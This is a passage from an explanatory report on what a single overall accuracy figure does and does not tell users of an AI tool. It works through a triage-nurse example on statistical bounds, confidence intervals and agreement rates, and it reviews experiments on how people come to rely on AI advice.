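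Results by age and sex won't necessarily reveal such a group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the information developers have on record.

Overall accuracy figures from several places can narrow the range of possible accuracies for each group. Suppose the tool is 80% accurate at a clinic where 20% of patients are children, and 60% accurate at another where 60% are children. If its accuracy for each age group is the same at both clinics, the two figures give two equations, which solve to 40% for children and 90% for adults. Without that assumption, its accuracy for children could be anything at the first clinic and anything from about 33% up at the second. The assumption is a strong one, because a clinic that sees many children may, for instance, keep better records on them, which could improve the tool's accuracy there.

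Elzayn and colleagues replace that assumption with weaker ones about the direction of such differences. Using one of these with US county data, they estimated that 61% to 81% of Democrats and 33% to 56% of Republicans were vaccinated against Covid-19. Their interval for the gap between the parties was about two-thirds narrower than the plain bounds allow. But they had totals from many counties with different mixes of voters, while a customer with one accuracy figure from a vendor has the equivalent of a single county's total.

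### Why no way of combining answers is safe

The nurse can use these bounds to check her plan to keep her own answer when she is sure. She is unsure about half of the patients, so the tool's accuracy for them is between 60% and 100%. Her plan will therefore make her right for between 77.5% and 97.5% of all patients. It may be much better than following the tool every time, or slightly worse, and she can't tell which from the tool's overall accuracy.

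The economics paper *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies a more general form of this choice, in which a decision-maker understands each source of information separately but not how the sources are related. In one example, a health agency must decide whom to treat for Covid when patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treatment is worth 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, so treating everyone with a cough yields ½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 on average. Deciding by fever alone yields 6.5. The paper proves that if nobody has studied the two symptoms together, no rule using both can guarantee more than 8.5.

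The same result holds for any decision with two possible states and two possible actions. The rule with the best guaranteed outcome uses the best single source and ignores the others. This supports following the tool every time, but the theorem assumes that the decision-maker knows how each source behaves in each state, which an overall accuracy figure does not provide. The rule is also chosen for its worst case, so a nurse with good reason to think that the tool does well on puzzling patients might sensibly risk a different one.

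Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider a person and a system that both give well-calibrated probabilities. A fixed rule turns those probabilities into a yes or no, for example by averaging them or going with whichever party is more confident. They conclude that any such rule will do worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless it essentially always defers to the same one.

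This happens because calibration over all cases does not guarantee calibration over the disagreements. Suppose the tool is 90% sure about each of 100 patients and right about 90 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the nurse disagrees with it on 12 of them, including all 10 it got wrong, the tool is right in only 2 of those disagreements.

Peng and colleagues allow one exception, when one party is completely certain, because a calibrated party that is certain is always right. Otherwise, combining two parties' predictions reliably helps only if the predictions are independent or it is known how the two parties behave together. Learning how they behave together requires records of both parties' predictions and the outcomes, which a user without per-case feedback doesn't have.

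### Rare outcomes

Overall accuracy is least informative when one answer is nearly always right. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis. A tool that answers "no" for everybody is correct for 950 patients, so it is 95% accurate, but it finds no cases. A tool that flags all 50 patients with sepsis and 50 others by mistake is also 95% accurate.

The subgroup bounds allow this because patients with sepsis make up 5% of all patients, so a tool that is wrong 5% of the time can make all its errors on them. To tell the two tools apart, the hospital needs to know what share of sepsis cases each one catches and what share of the other patients each one correctly clears.

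A user who knows roughly how common the outcome is can at least compare the stated accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. A triage tool that is right 80% of the time must have real skill if half of all patients need a doctor at once, but if only a fifth of them do, it could reach 80% by telling everyone to wait.

Two outputs of the same tool can also deserve very different amounts of trust. The second sepsis tool's alarms are right half of the time, while its all-clears are always right. The nurse can see which one she has, but the 95% accuracy figure is a poor guide to how much she should trust either.

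### Too few cases, or the wrong ones

So far the 80% has been exact, but in practice it is an estimate from a limited number of cases. If a manager tells the nurse that the tool was right about 16 of the last 20 patients, a suitable way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed accuracy *q* over *n* cases, its ends are

[q + z²/2n ± z·√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

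where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With q = 0.8 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. It includes the nurse's own 75%, so these 20 patients can't settle whether she should follow the tool. She would need about 290 patients, with the tool still right for 80% of them, before the lower end rose above 75%.

The more familiar method, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give her 62% to 98%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both methods on simulated results with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. That interval also has zero width when a system gets everything right, whereas the Wilson interval for 20 correct answers out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests,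 and they warn that a large test often consists of small sub-tasks. If 4 of the nurse's 20 patients were children and the tool was right about 2 of them, its accuracy for children could plausibly be anything from 15% to 85%.

Users need to know the number of cases to calculate such an interval, but developers often publish only a percentage. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers presenting benchmarks report any statistics. Arawjo's software for analysing test results does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items.

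More test cases do not help if they are unlike the ones the user sees. The triage tool was 80% accurate when 70% of patients had injuries. At a clinic where only 40% do, its accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 45% = 65%. If the nurse there must either always follow the tool or always ignore it, she should ignore it, as she should whenever injuries make up less than 60% of arrivals. Yet she would follow it if she relied on the stated 80%. With separate accuracy figures for injuries and other cases, she could calculate the tool's accuracy at her own clinic. She could also follow the tool only for injuries, which would make her right for 83% of patients.

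Group figures solve this problem only if accuracy within each group stays the same. It may change if, for instance, the new clinic records symptoms differently or uses other equipment. Hospitals have bought prediction tools that did much worse on their own patients than in the developer's tests. If accuracy within groups changes, the nurse needs evidence from her own clinic.

### Learning from agreement

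The nurse does have one source of local evidence that needs no outcomes, namely how often the tool agrees with her. People who lack feedback do seem to judge a system partly in this way. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula that connects agreement with accuracy in a yes/no task. The two parties agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and the user's accuracy is *h*, the agreement rate is

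g = a·h + (1 − a)(1 − h)

which she can solve for the tool's accuracy:

a = (g + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

A nurse who is right 75% of the time and agrees with the tool about 65% of patients can infer that the tool is (0.65 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 80% accurate. If she treated the agreement rate as the tool's accuracy, she would wrongly conclude that the tool was less accurate than she is. Even a perfect tool would agree with her only 75% of the time. As Pescetelli and Yeung note, someone who relies on simple agreement can never discover that an adviser is better than they are.

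The correction works only if she knows her own accuracy. At the same agreement rate of 65%, she will estimate the tool's accuracy at 69% and ignore it if she believes she is right 90% of the time. If she believes she is right 70% of the time, she will estimate it at 88%. A user who is no better than chance (h = 0.5) learns nothing from the agreement rate, because she will agree with any tool half of the time. Without feedback, she has no obvious way to find out how accurate she is.

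If the nurse trusts that the vendor's 80% accuracy figure holds at her clinic, she can work backwards from the agreement rate to infer that her own accuracy is 75%. An overconfident nurse would learn from this that she should defer to the tool more.

She would need many patients for either calculation. With h = 0.75, converting the agreement rate into an accuracy doubles any error in the rate. If she agrees with the tool on 13 of 20 patients, the Wilson interval for agreement is about 43% to 82%, and the tool's accuracy could be anywhere from 37% to 100%.

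Pescetelli and Yeung also describe a subtler method, in which people give more weight to agreement when they are confident. If the nurse is right for 95% of the patients she feels sure about, she will agree with an 80% accurate tool on 77% of them, which is close to the tool's true accuracy. Her confidence partly replaces the missing feedback. This works only if she is right more often when she feels sure and the tool is about as accurate for those patients as for the rest.

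A third judge could remove the need to know *h*. If a colleague assesses the same patients, there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. Suppose the nurse and the tool agree on 65% of patients, the tool and the colleague on 62%, and the nurse and the colleague on 60%. If all three make independent errors and each is better than chance, the only solution is 80% for the tool, 75% for the nurse and 70% for the colleague. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger developed efficient methods for larger groups of classifiers in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014). However, *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) argues that a solution for three classifiers published by Platanios and colleagues is wrong even when the classifiers' errors are independent. Part of the difficulty is what "independent" means, since two judges' errors can be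 independent among patients who need a doctor and among those who can wait, but still be linked overall because both judges find one of those groups harder.

### When both make the same mistakes

Shared difficulty alone can invalidate the nurse's calculation. In the original example, she was equally accurate with injuries and illnesses. Suppose instead that she is right for 90% of injuries and 40% of illnesses, which still averages to 75%. The tool's accuracy is unchanged, and she and the tool still err independently within each group. But they now agree about 75.5% of patients, so the formula gives the tool an accuracy of 101%.

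An impossible answer at least warns her that something is wrong. Usually there is no such warning. If *b* is the share of cases in which both are wrong, the relation that holds whether or not errors are independent is

g = a + h − 1 + 2b

With g = 0.65 and h = 0.75, this gives a = 0.9 − 2b. If their errors were independent, *b* would be 5% and the tool would be 80% accurate. If they were both wrong about 15% of patients, the tool would be only 60% accurate, with the same agreement rate. *b* can range from 0 to 25%, so the tool's accuracy can range from 90% down to 40%. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives an equivalent relation and shows that shared errors can also cancel out a checker's own mistakes. In its four-case example, a model is right half of the time, and a checker that is no better than chance agrees with it exactly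 half of the time. Raw agreement then happens to equal the model's accuracy, but a user without the answers could not know that.

Users who can't judge an AI system's answers themselves may compare them with another system's, but there is strong evidence that systems share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Kim and colleagues also scored models using another model's answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the one used as the key, because shared mistakes counted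 as correct. It understated the accuracy of better models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so a second person may be a better check on an AI system than a second AI system is.

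Consulting more models does not necessarily give a user more accurate answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answer key could not have known which one to believe.

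## Experiments in which people learn only an overall accuracy

A nurse who knows only that a triage tool is right more often than she is should follow it every time. In experiments, people who hear that a system is very accurate follow it more, but on average they still overrule it more than its accuracy justifies. How often they overrule it seems to depend a lot on how good they think they are at the task, which the system's accuracy figure doesn't measure.

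### What a stated figure does

Yin and colleagues tested whether laypeople's trust in a model depends on its stated accuracy, and whether it still does after they have seen the model perform. They recruited 1,994 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again, first on their own and then after seeing the model's answer.

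Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy. The rest were each told that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large earlier data set, and they saw that figure again with every prediction. The figures were all true, because Yin and colleagues had trained four models that reached these accuracies on 500 test cases. All four models gave the same answers for the 40 dates in the experiment, so differences between the groups came from the stated figure and not from the advice.

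After the first 20 dates, a screen showed each participant their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. Participants never learned whether any particular prediction was right. They then worked through the other 20 dates.

The table gives the effect of stated accuracy as η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between people that stated accuracy explains.

| Measure | η² before the screen | η² after the screen |
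|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

Before the screen, the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched from their own answer to the model's, compared with 1.4% after it. These percentages are η² values, which depend on the squared differences between groups, so a fall of three-quarters means that the differences shrank by roughly half. The stated accuracy still influenced people once they had seen the model at work, but less than before.

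They also didn't respond to every increase in the figure. Before the screen, people who had been given no figure followed the model about as often as people who had been told 60% or 70%, and people who had been told 90% or 95% followed it more. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) puts agreement with the model at about 75% when people had no figure, and only 80% when the figure was 90% or 95%. Users may therefore rely on a model about as much when its vendor publishes no accuracy figure as when the vendor reports 60%.

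Nearly everyone relied on the model too little. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants were at least as accurate as the model on the first 20 dates, so the other 97% would have got more of those dates right by adopting all of its answers. Relying on it too little was excusable before the screen showed them both scores, especially in the groups told the model was 60% accurate, because someone who believes she is right two times in three has no reason to defer to such a model. After seeing both scores, every group followed the model more than before, but none came close to following it every time.

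Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer on top of a flat $1.50, but this did not detectably change how much they relied on the model. As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, the bonuses could not exceed $4, so the result is weak evidence about decisions that could harm a patient.

### When the model's record contradicts the figure

The 80% on the screen was close enough to most of the stated figures that participants could believe both. Yin and colleagues sharpened the contrast in a follow-up with 757 new people. Participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate and then learned that it had been right about either 11 or all of the first 20 dates.

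Among people who saw a perfect record, those who had read a stated accuracy of 90% still followed the model more afterwards than those who had read 60%. The difference was no longer statistically significant among people who saw a record of 55% (p = 0.515 for the switch fraction).

A poor record may erase the effect of the stated figure, or the gap between 60% and 90% may have been too small for the experiment to detect any remaining effect. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, supports the second explanation. It used stated figures of 50% and 90%, and these had an effect even after a record of 55%. The same experiment compared records of 55%, 80% and 100% on the first 20 dates. Everyone then saw identical advice on 20 more dates. People relied more on a model with a better record, whichever figure they had read at the start.

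People who had read a figure of 90% could reasonably discount it after seeing 11 correct answers out of 20 (55%). The Wilson interval for that result runs from about 34% to 74%, which includes 60% but is far below 90%. They could fairly conclude that the earlier test did not apply to these dates.

People's reaction to a record of 80% is harder to justify. Getting 16 answers right out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy of 60%, 70% or 90%. The stated figure came from a much larger data set, so it was the better evidence unless people suspected that the earlier daters were different. People still gave it far less weight than before. Yin and colleagues warn that users may come to distrust an accurate model because its first few results are poor, and they recommend telling people how uncertain a short record is.

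### Comparing the model with oneself

Yin and colleagues then examined which comparison led to these changes in trust. People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate, and then saw it get 80% right, followed it slightly more. If they had been comparing its record with its stated accuracy, they should have trusted it less.

Perhaps people compared their own score with the model's stated accuracy. To test this, the researchers looked at the 176 participants who had scored above the stated accuracy of 60% or 70% but below the model's actual 80%. If people made this comparison, these participants should have concluded that they were better than the model and relied on it less. Instead, their switch fraction rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the group, although some groups were too small for the rise to be statistically significant.

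The remaining explanation is that people compared their own score with the model's record, and this fits most of the data. The exception was among people who read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%. Those who had scored below 55% themselves should have relied on the model more afterwards, but they did not. The large gap between the stated and observed accuracy seems to have put them off. This was an exploratory analysis of existing data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

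The screen showed participants their own score as well as the model's. If people judge a model against themselves, this gave them more help than a nurse gets from the vendor's figure. Participants may have relied on the model more after the screen partly because they learned that it was good and partly because they learned that their own answers were poor. The experiments cannot separate these effects because no group saw the model's total alone.

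### Agreement in place of a record

Lu and Yin used the same task to study people who hear nothing about a model's accuracy. They first asked 315 people to rate their confidence in predictions about 214 dates. They then chose 20 of these dates on which at least 80% of people gave the same answer and most felt sure of it. The majority was right about only 14 of the 20.

The 301 participants in the experiment itself worked through these 20 dates with one of three simulated models. The models agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% and 100% of the dates, but each was right about exactly 14. To keep accuracy constant, Lu and Yin changed the models' answers in pairs, making a model contradict the majority on one date that the majority had right and one that it had wrong.

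All participants then saw the same advice on ten further dates that people find hard to predict. Participants switched to their model's answer more often if it had agreed with them the most than if it had agreed the least, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations (Cohen's d). They also rated the model that had agreed with them more as more accurate, competent and reliable, and tended to follow it more whether its advice was right or wrong.

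This habit can lead people to rely less on the more useful model. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes as the majority, so it could not correct any of them. The model that agreed on 40% of the dates was right about all six, though it made six mistakes on other dates. Participants relied on it less, even though they had more to learn from it.

Agreement can still be a good guide if the two parties' mistakes are unrelated. Pescetelli and Yeung showed 46 volunteers two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which box held more and how sure they were. A recorded adviser then gave an opinion, with either "I'm sure" or "I think", and the volunteers could revise their answers. The four advisers differed in how often they were right and in how well their expressed confidence matched their accuracy.

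Half of the volunteers never heard whether an answer was correct, but they too came to value accurate and well-calibrated advisers more. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung linked the advisers' errors to the volunteers' own. Volunteers with and without feedback then trusted advisers differently, in ways the researchers could predict from the shared errors. The advisers had human faces and voices, so the study is not direct evidence about AI, but the results with simulated models suggest that people judge AI advisers in the same way.

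People's confidence also affects how they respond when a model disagrees with them. In another experiment without performance information, Lu and Yin gave 402 people 12 dates to judge and a model that was right about 10 of them. They independently varied whether people felt sure on the dates where the model agreed with the majority and on the dates where it did not. People relied on the model less after it contradicted them on dates they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it. If most of the agreement was on dates they found hard, these contradictions had no detectable effect.

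The participants' guesses about accuracy suggest why. People who had felt unsure when they agreed with the model guessed that it was less accurate, but they also gave lower guesses for their own accuracy. The difference between their guesses for the model and for themselves followed much the same pattern as reliance. Lu and Yin see a risk for users who feel they know little about a task, because they may give too little weight to the model when it contradicts them on something they do know.

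This experiment is weaker than the one with 301 people. The groups agreed with the model at different rates, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 participants who had agreed with it on at most 8 of the 12 dates. Selecting people by their behaviour during an experiment removes some of the protection that random assignment gives.

### What one total changes

A single overall accuracy figure was enough to displace agreement as the main influence on reliance. Lu and Yin gave 466 new participants the 20 dates that people felt sure about, with models that agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants then saw the model's accuracy on those dates, again either 50% or 80%. They did not see their own score, so of these experiments, this one is closest to the position of a nurse with one overall figure.

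On the next ten dates, people who had seen an accuracy of 80% followed the model more than people who had seen 50% (d = 0.39 for the agreement fraction and 0.32 for the switch fraction). How often the model had agreed with the majority no longer had a significant main effect.

Lu and Yin see a benefit in relying on overall accuracy, because it can correct people who trust a model only because it shares their mistakes. They also see a risk, because the overall accuracy in this experiment covered only 20 dates, and people who judge the model by that figure alone ignore what they could still learn from agreeing or disagreeing with the model.

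Participants may still have been influenced by how often the model had agreed with them. The effect of agreement on the switch fraction differed between the two accuracy levels (p = 0.029 for the interaction). Agreement made little difference at 50% accuracy. At 80%, people whose model had agreed with them less tended to follow it more, though this difference was not significant on its own (p = 0.166). Lu and Yin suggest that these participants, who could not work out their own scores, began to doubt themselves when a model that had often disagreed with them turned out to be accurate.

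Such doubt is justified, as simple counting shows. Suppose a participant disagreed with the model on 10 of the 20 dates and then learns that it judged 16 correctly. Because the task is yes/no, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The model made only 4 mistakes, so she was right in at most 4 of the 10 disagreements and on at most 14 of the 20 dates overall. She therefore knows that the model did better. If she had disagreed with it on only 4 dates, her score could be anywhere from 12 to 20, and she would have less reason to defer.

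A clinic could use the same count by giving its nurses the tool's total for their own last 100 patients. Each nurse who had noted her first judgements could then work out the range her own accuracy falls in, without learning any patient's outcome. The vendor's figure wouldn't work because it covers other patients.

Higher trust also did not mean greater reliance in this experiment. Among people who saw an accuracy of 80%, those whose model had agreed with them more still described it as more competent and reliable, but they did not follow it more.

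### An overall figure beside a confidence score

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested whether users prefer a confidence score, which is about the case at hand, to an average over past cases. In the speed-dating task, 1,224 participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate. The confidence scores they saw were always between 0.5 and 0.8 for some participants and between 0.8 and 1 for others. After 20 dates, participants learned their own accuracy and the model's, which was 55% or 95%.

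Before that screen, high confidence scores made people believe more strongly that a prediction was right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. The stated accuracy did affect behaviour. Among people whose model would later prove 55% accurate, reading a stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% raised the switch fraction by 5.5 percentage points. The next table shows the effects after the screen, in Cohen's d.

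| Measure | High or low confidence | Stated 90% or 60% | Observed 95% or 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | None found | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | None found | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | None found | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

The model's record on 20 dates had by far the largest effect on behaviour. As in the earlier experiments, a high stated accuracy increased reliance mainly when the record was also good.

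Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat an accuracy figure as a fact and a confidence score as the model's own estimate. They add that confidence may have had its one effect only because participants stayed close to the model's number when stating their own belief. Participants had to give that belief on the same 0-to-1 scale shortly after seeing the model's confidence.

The study's design may understate how useful confidence scores can be. Each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so the scores amounted to little more than a second overall figure. Also, only one of the four models produced scores that clearly correlated with whether its predictions were right, so participants lost little by ignoring the scores from the other three.

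The results agree well with those of Yin and colleagues, but the confirmation is limited because both studies used the same speed-dating data, recruited from the same website, and had Ming Yin as an author. She is also an author of the study with Lu. Evidence from other tasks is therefore especially useful.

### Whether people understand the percentage

A study by He and colleagues tested the hypothesis that people underuse accurate systems because a percentage means little to them. The 281 participants judged ten loan applications, deciding first alone and then again after seeing the system's advice. One group saw only the advice. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with a comparison, for example that this was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains.

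Neither the figure nor the comparisons had a significant effect on reliance. People who saw a comparison made correct final decisions 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw the figure without a comparison and 54% for those who saw only the advice. The system was right about seven of the ten applications, so all three groups would have done better by copying it.

This is consistent with the speed-dating results, where people who read 60% or 70% also behaved much like people who read nothing, and 75% is close to those figures. The loan study was also small. He and colleagues sized it to detect an effect about as large as the full range of figures had on the switch fraction in the speed-dating experiment, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

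It is unclear whether the comparisons helped anyone understand the figure. Participants who knew the subject of the comparison well said they understood the system better, but the study did not test their understanding. Of the 57 people who commented unfavourably on the comparisons, 14 said the percentage was clear enough without one. Others let their feelings about the thing compared affect their view of the system. For example, one participant who considered weather forecasts usually wrong thought the same of the system. Participants' skill with numbers made no significant difference to their reliance. In a follow-up, He and colleagues gave 248 people comparisons from several subjects, which again failed to produce appropriate reliance.

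He and colleagues conclude that people probably relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own skill. In their pilot study, twenty people who judged the applications without advice were right only 43% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin and leaves much room for overestimation. But the main study did not measure how accurate participants thought they were, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

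In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) studied people's beliefs about their own ability. In their experiment, AI assistance helped people with low ability more than people with high ability. Among people of equal ability, it helped those who judged their ability accurately more than those who did not. People who knew they were weak at the task gained the most. The researchers estimate that if everyone judged their ability correctly, AI would reduce the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much as it did.

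This suggests that a nurse at the clinic may need to know her own accuracy as much as the tool's. Yin and colleagues similarly propose that people try a task themselves before using a model for it, to see how good they are at it. The clinic could have its nurses do this on old cases whose diagnoses it already has, even if the vendor never releases more than a single overall accuracy figure.

### How a clinic differs from a speed-dating experiment

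Nurses may respond to an accuracy figure differently from these participants, who had no training in the task and were bad at it. In the study by Rechkemmer and Yin, participants' own answers were correct for about 54% of the first 20 dates. Someone who does little better than guessing loses little by handing the task to a model that is 80% accurate. A nurse who judges 75% of patients correctly has more to contribute, and probably a better sense of which patients she understands. Her decisions to overrule the tool might do less harm than the participants' did, or she might be too proud of her training to defer when she should.

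The nurse's mistakes also differ in severity, because sending home a patient who needs a doctor is much worse than calling a doctor for one who could wait. Wrong predictions about a speed date are equally bad in either direction, so a participant could side with whoever is right more often. The nurse, however, may be right to overrule a tool that is more accurate than she is when its output is "wait", and to accept its output when it is "urgent". An experimenter who counted only agreements and switches would record that as inconsistent trust.

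Longer use could improve or worsen a person's judgment of the tool. The median participant in the study by Rechkemmer and Yin finished in about 17 minutes, after 40 predictions, whereas a nurse might use the tool for years. If the clinic gave her regular totals, her record of the tool would soon be long enough to justify the weight that participants gave to 20 dates. Without those totals, she could spend years judging the tool by how often it agrees with her.

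The effect of a stated accuracy on people rating dates or loans is a poor basis for predicting its effect on nurses or users of language models, partly because the advice takes a different form. All the speed-dating and loan participants gave their own answer before they saw the model's, and Rechkemmer and Yin note that showing the model's answer first might have changed their results. In a busy department, the tool's output may be on the screen before the nurse has formed a view. The advice in the experiments was also a bare yes or no, from a source with no commercial interest. A language model can give reasons for its answer, which a user may find convincing even when the answer is wrong, and its published accuracy often comes from test questions unlike the user's.

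## Experiments that add feedback or information about single cases

A user who finds a language model's reasons convincing may still learn to doubt it, but only if she finds out that it has been wrong a few times. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this feedback. In four experiments, people discussed a series of questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, that was instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Only some of the people learned the correct answer after each conversation.

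### Learning from a model's mistakes

Psychology students took part in the first three experiments. They first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and in the first two experiments they did no better than guessing (49% correct). Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again.

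In the first four conversations, the model established a track record by arguing for the correct answer all four times, twice or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer, and Jones and colleagues counted how many students switched to the model's position.

In the first experiment, 123 students received feedback after every conversation. On the fifth question, 95% switched if the model had been right every time, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The 128 students in the second experiment received no feedback, and the model's record made no difference to how many switched (90%, 88% and 89%, respectively).

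In those experiments the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. It also randomly assigned students to feedback or no feedback, and for about half of them it replaced the conversation with a one-line message stating an answer.

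| Advice and record on the first four questions | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line message, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line message, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

When students received feedback, they were about three times as likely to follow the model in conversation if it had been right before. Without feedback, slightly more students followed the model that had always been wrong, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

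Because the model's last answer was always wrong, every figure in the table is a rate of over-reliance. Feedback reduced students' over-reliance on the bad model but increased it on the good one, whose rare mistake misled 67% of those with feedback and 38% of those without. They had some reason to defer to the good model, since participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, and a model with a perfect record might well have been more accurate. But that record covered only four questions, and four right answers out of four are consistent with a true accuracy as low as 51%.

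The fourth experiment recruited 386 adults online. Of these, 263 received advice, either from GPT-5 or from another participant, and all of them got feedback. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant. In the first conversation, before GPT-5 had any record, 83% of the people it disagreed with followed its advice. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models tends to start high, and that people lose it when they see evidence of errors. If so, withholding feedback mostly keeps users from seeing reasons to trust a model less.

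### What people noticed without being told

The students without feedback could tell some bad arguments from good ones. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the model disagreed with them, 83% switched if the model was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they also said that the always-right model had made fewer incorrect statements. Yet on the last question they followed both models equally.

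Jones and colleagues suggest that a student who rejects a bad argument may keep her own answer without being sure enough of it to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. They also found that people's ability to resist false arguments depended on their confidence. When they pooled the trials in which the model's record could not explain the result, a person who was 90% confident in her answer was about 17 percentage points easier to persuade of a truth than of a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People probably consult an assistant most often when they have little confidence in their own answer, which is when they can barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

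The design also removed a cue that people normally have, which is how often the model agrees with them. Lu and Yin had found that people without feedback judge a model this way. Here the model agreed with each student's first answer on exactly two of the first four questions, whatever its accuracy, so students could learn nothing from its agreement. Outside the laboratory, an assistant that is always wrong would usually contradict things its user knows well, so the user might notice the errors sooner.

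### Four verdicts or one total

None of the groups received an overall accuracy figure. The instructions said only that the adviser might not always be correct.

However, when a model is always right or always wrong, people can work out from a total whether each answer was right. If a student had learned after the fourth conversation that the model was right on "0 of 4" questions, she would have known that each of its answers was wrong. The 67% and 21% in the table therefore show what people gain from having some accuracy information rather than none. A single score might have had the same effect, although a reminder after each conversation is harder to ignore. The third experiment left out the condition in which the model was right some of the time, the only one where people couldn't have worked out from a total which answers were right.

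Students also learned from the feedback how well they were doing themselves. A student who finds out that two of her most confident answers were wrong has a new reason to defer to anyone, and the experiments can't separate the effect of that from the effect of what she learned about the model.

A model that is wrong every time is also easy to learn about. Nurses would need many more verdicts to distinguish an 80% accurate triage tool from a 60% accurate one. But they would have more time and better reasons to pay attention than the students, who had five short conversations in a single session and earned nothing for correct answers.

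### Relying more or relying better

Per-case feedback could help users by showing them how good a system is overall or by showing them where it fails. Users can learn only the first from an overall accuracy figure. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on which of these happens.

People recruited through two websites, 800 from one and 711 from the other, took part in the same speed-dating experiment. They estimated the chance that each of 12 couples would want a second date, then revised each estimate after seeing an AI's estimate. Some participants learned what the couple had decided before moving on to the next couple. Some also saw a chart of the factors behind the AI's predictions in general or behind its prediction for that couple.

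To measure reliance, Ahn and colleagues calculated the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who moves from 40% to 60% after seeing the AI's estimate of 80% has moved halfway to that estimate, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its estimate.

Outcome feedback raised this weight by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had smaller, less reliable effects. Feedback also made people's final estimates more accurate in the first experiment, but the improvement in the second was small enough to be due to chance.

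The results for people who saw no charts suggest why accuracy improved less than reliance.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that improved after the AI's advice | 57% | 57% |
| Estimates that got worse | 21% | 23% |
| Estimates that did not change | 22% | 20% |
| Average fall in error where estimates improved | 31% | 43% |
| Average rise in error where estimates got worse | 62% | 72% |
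| Overall fall in error | 15% | 19% |

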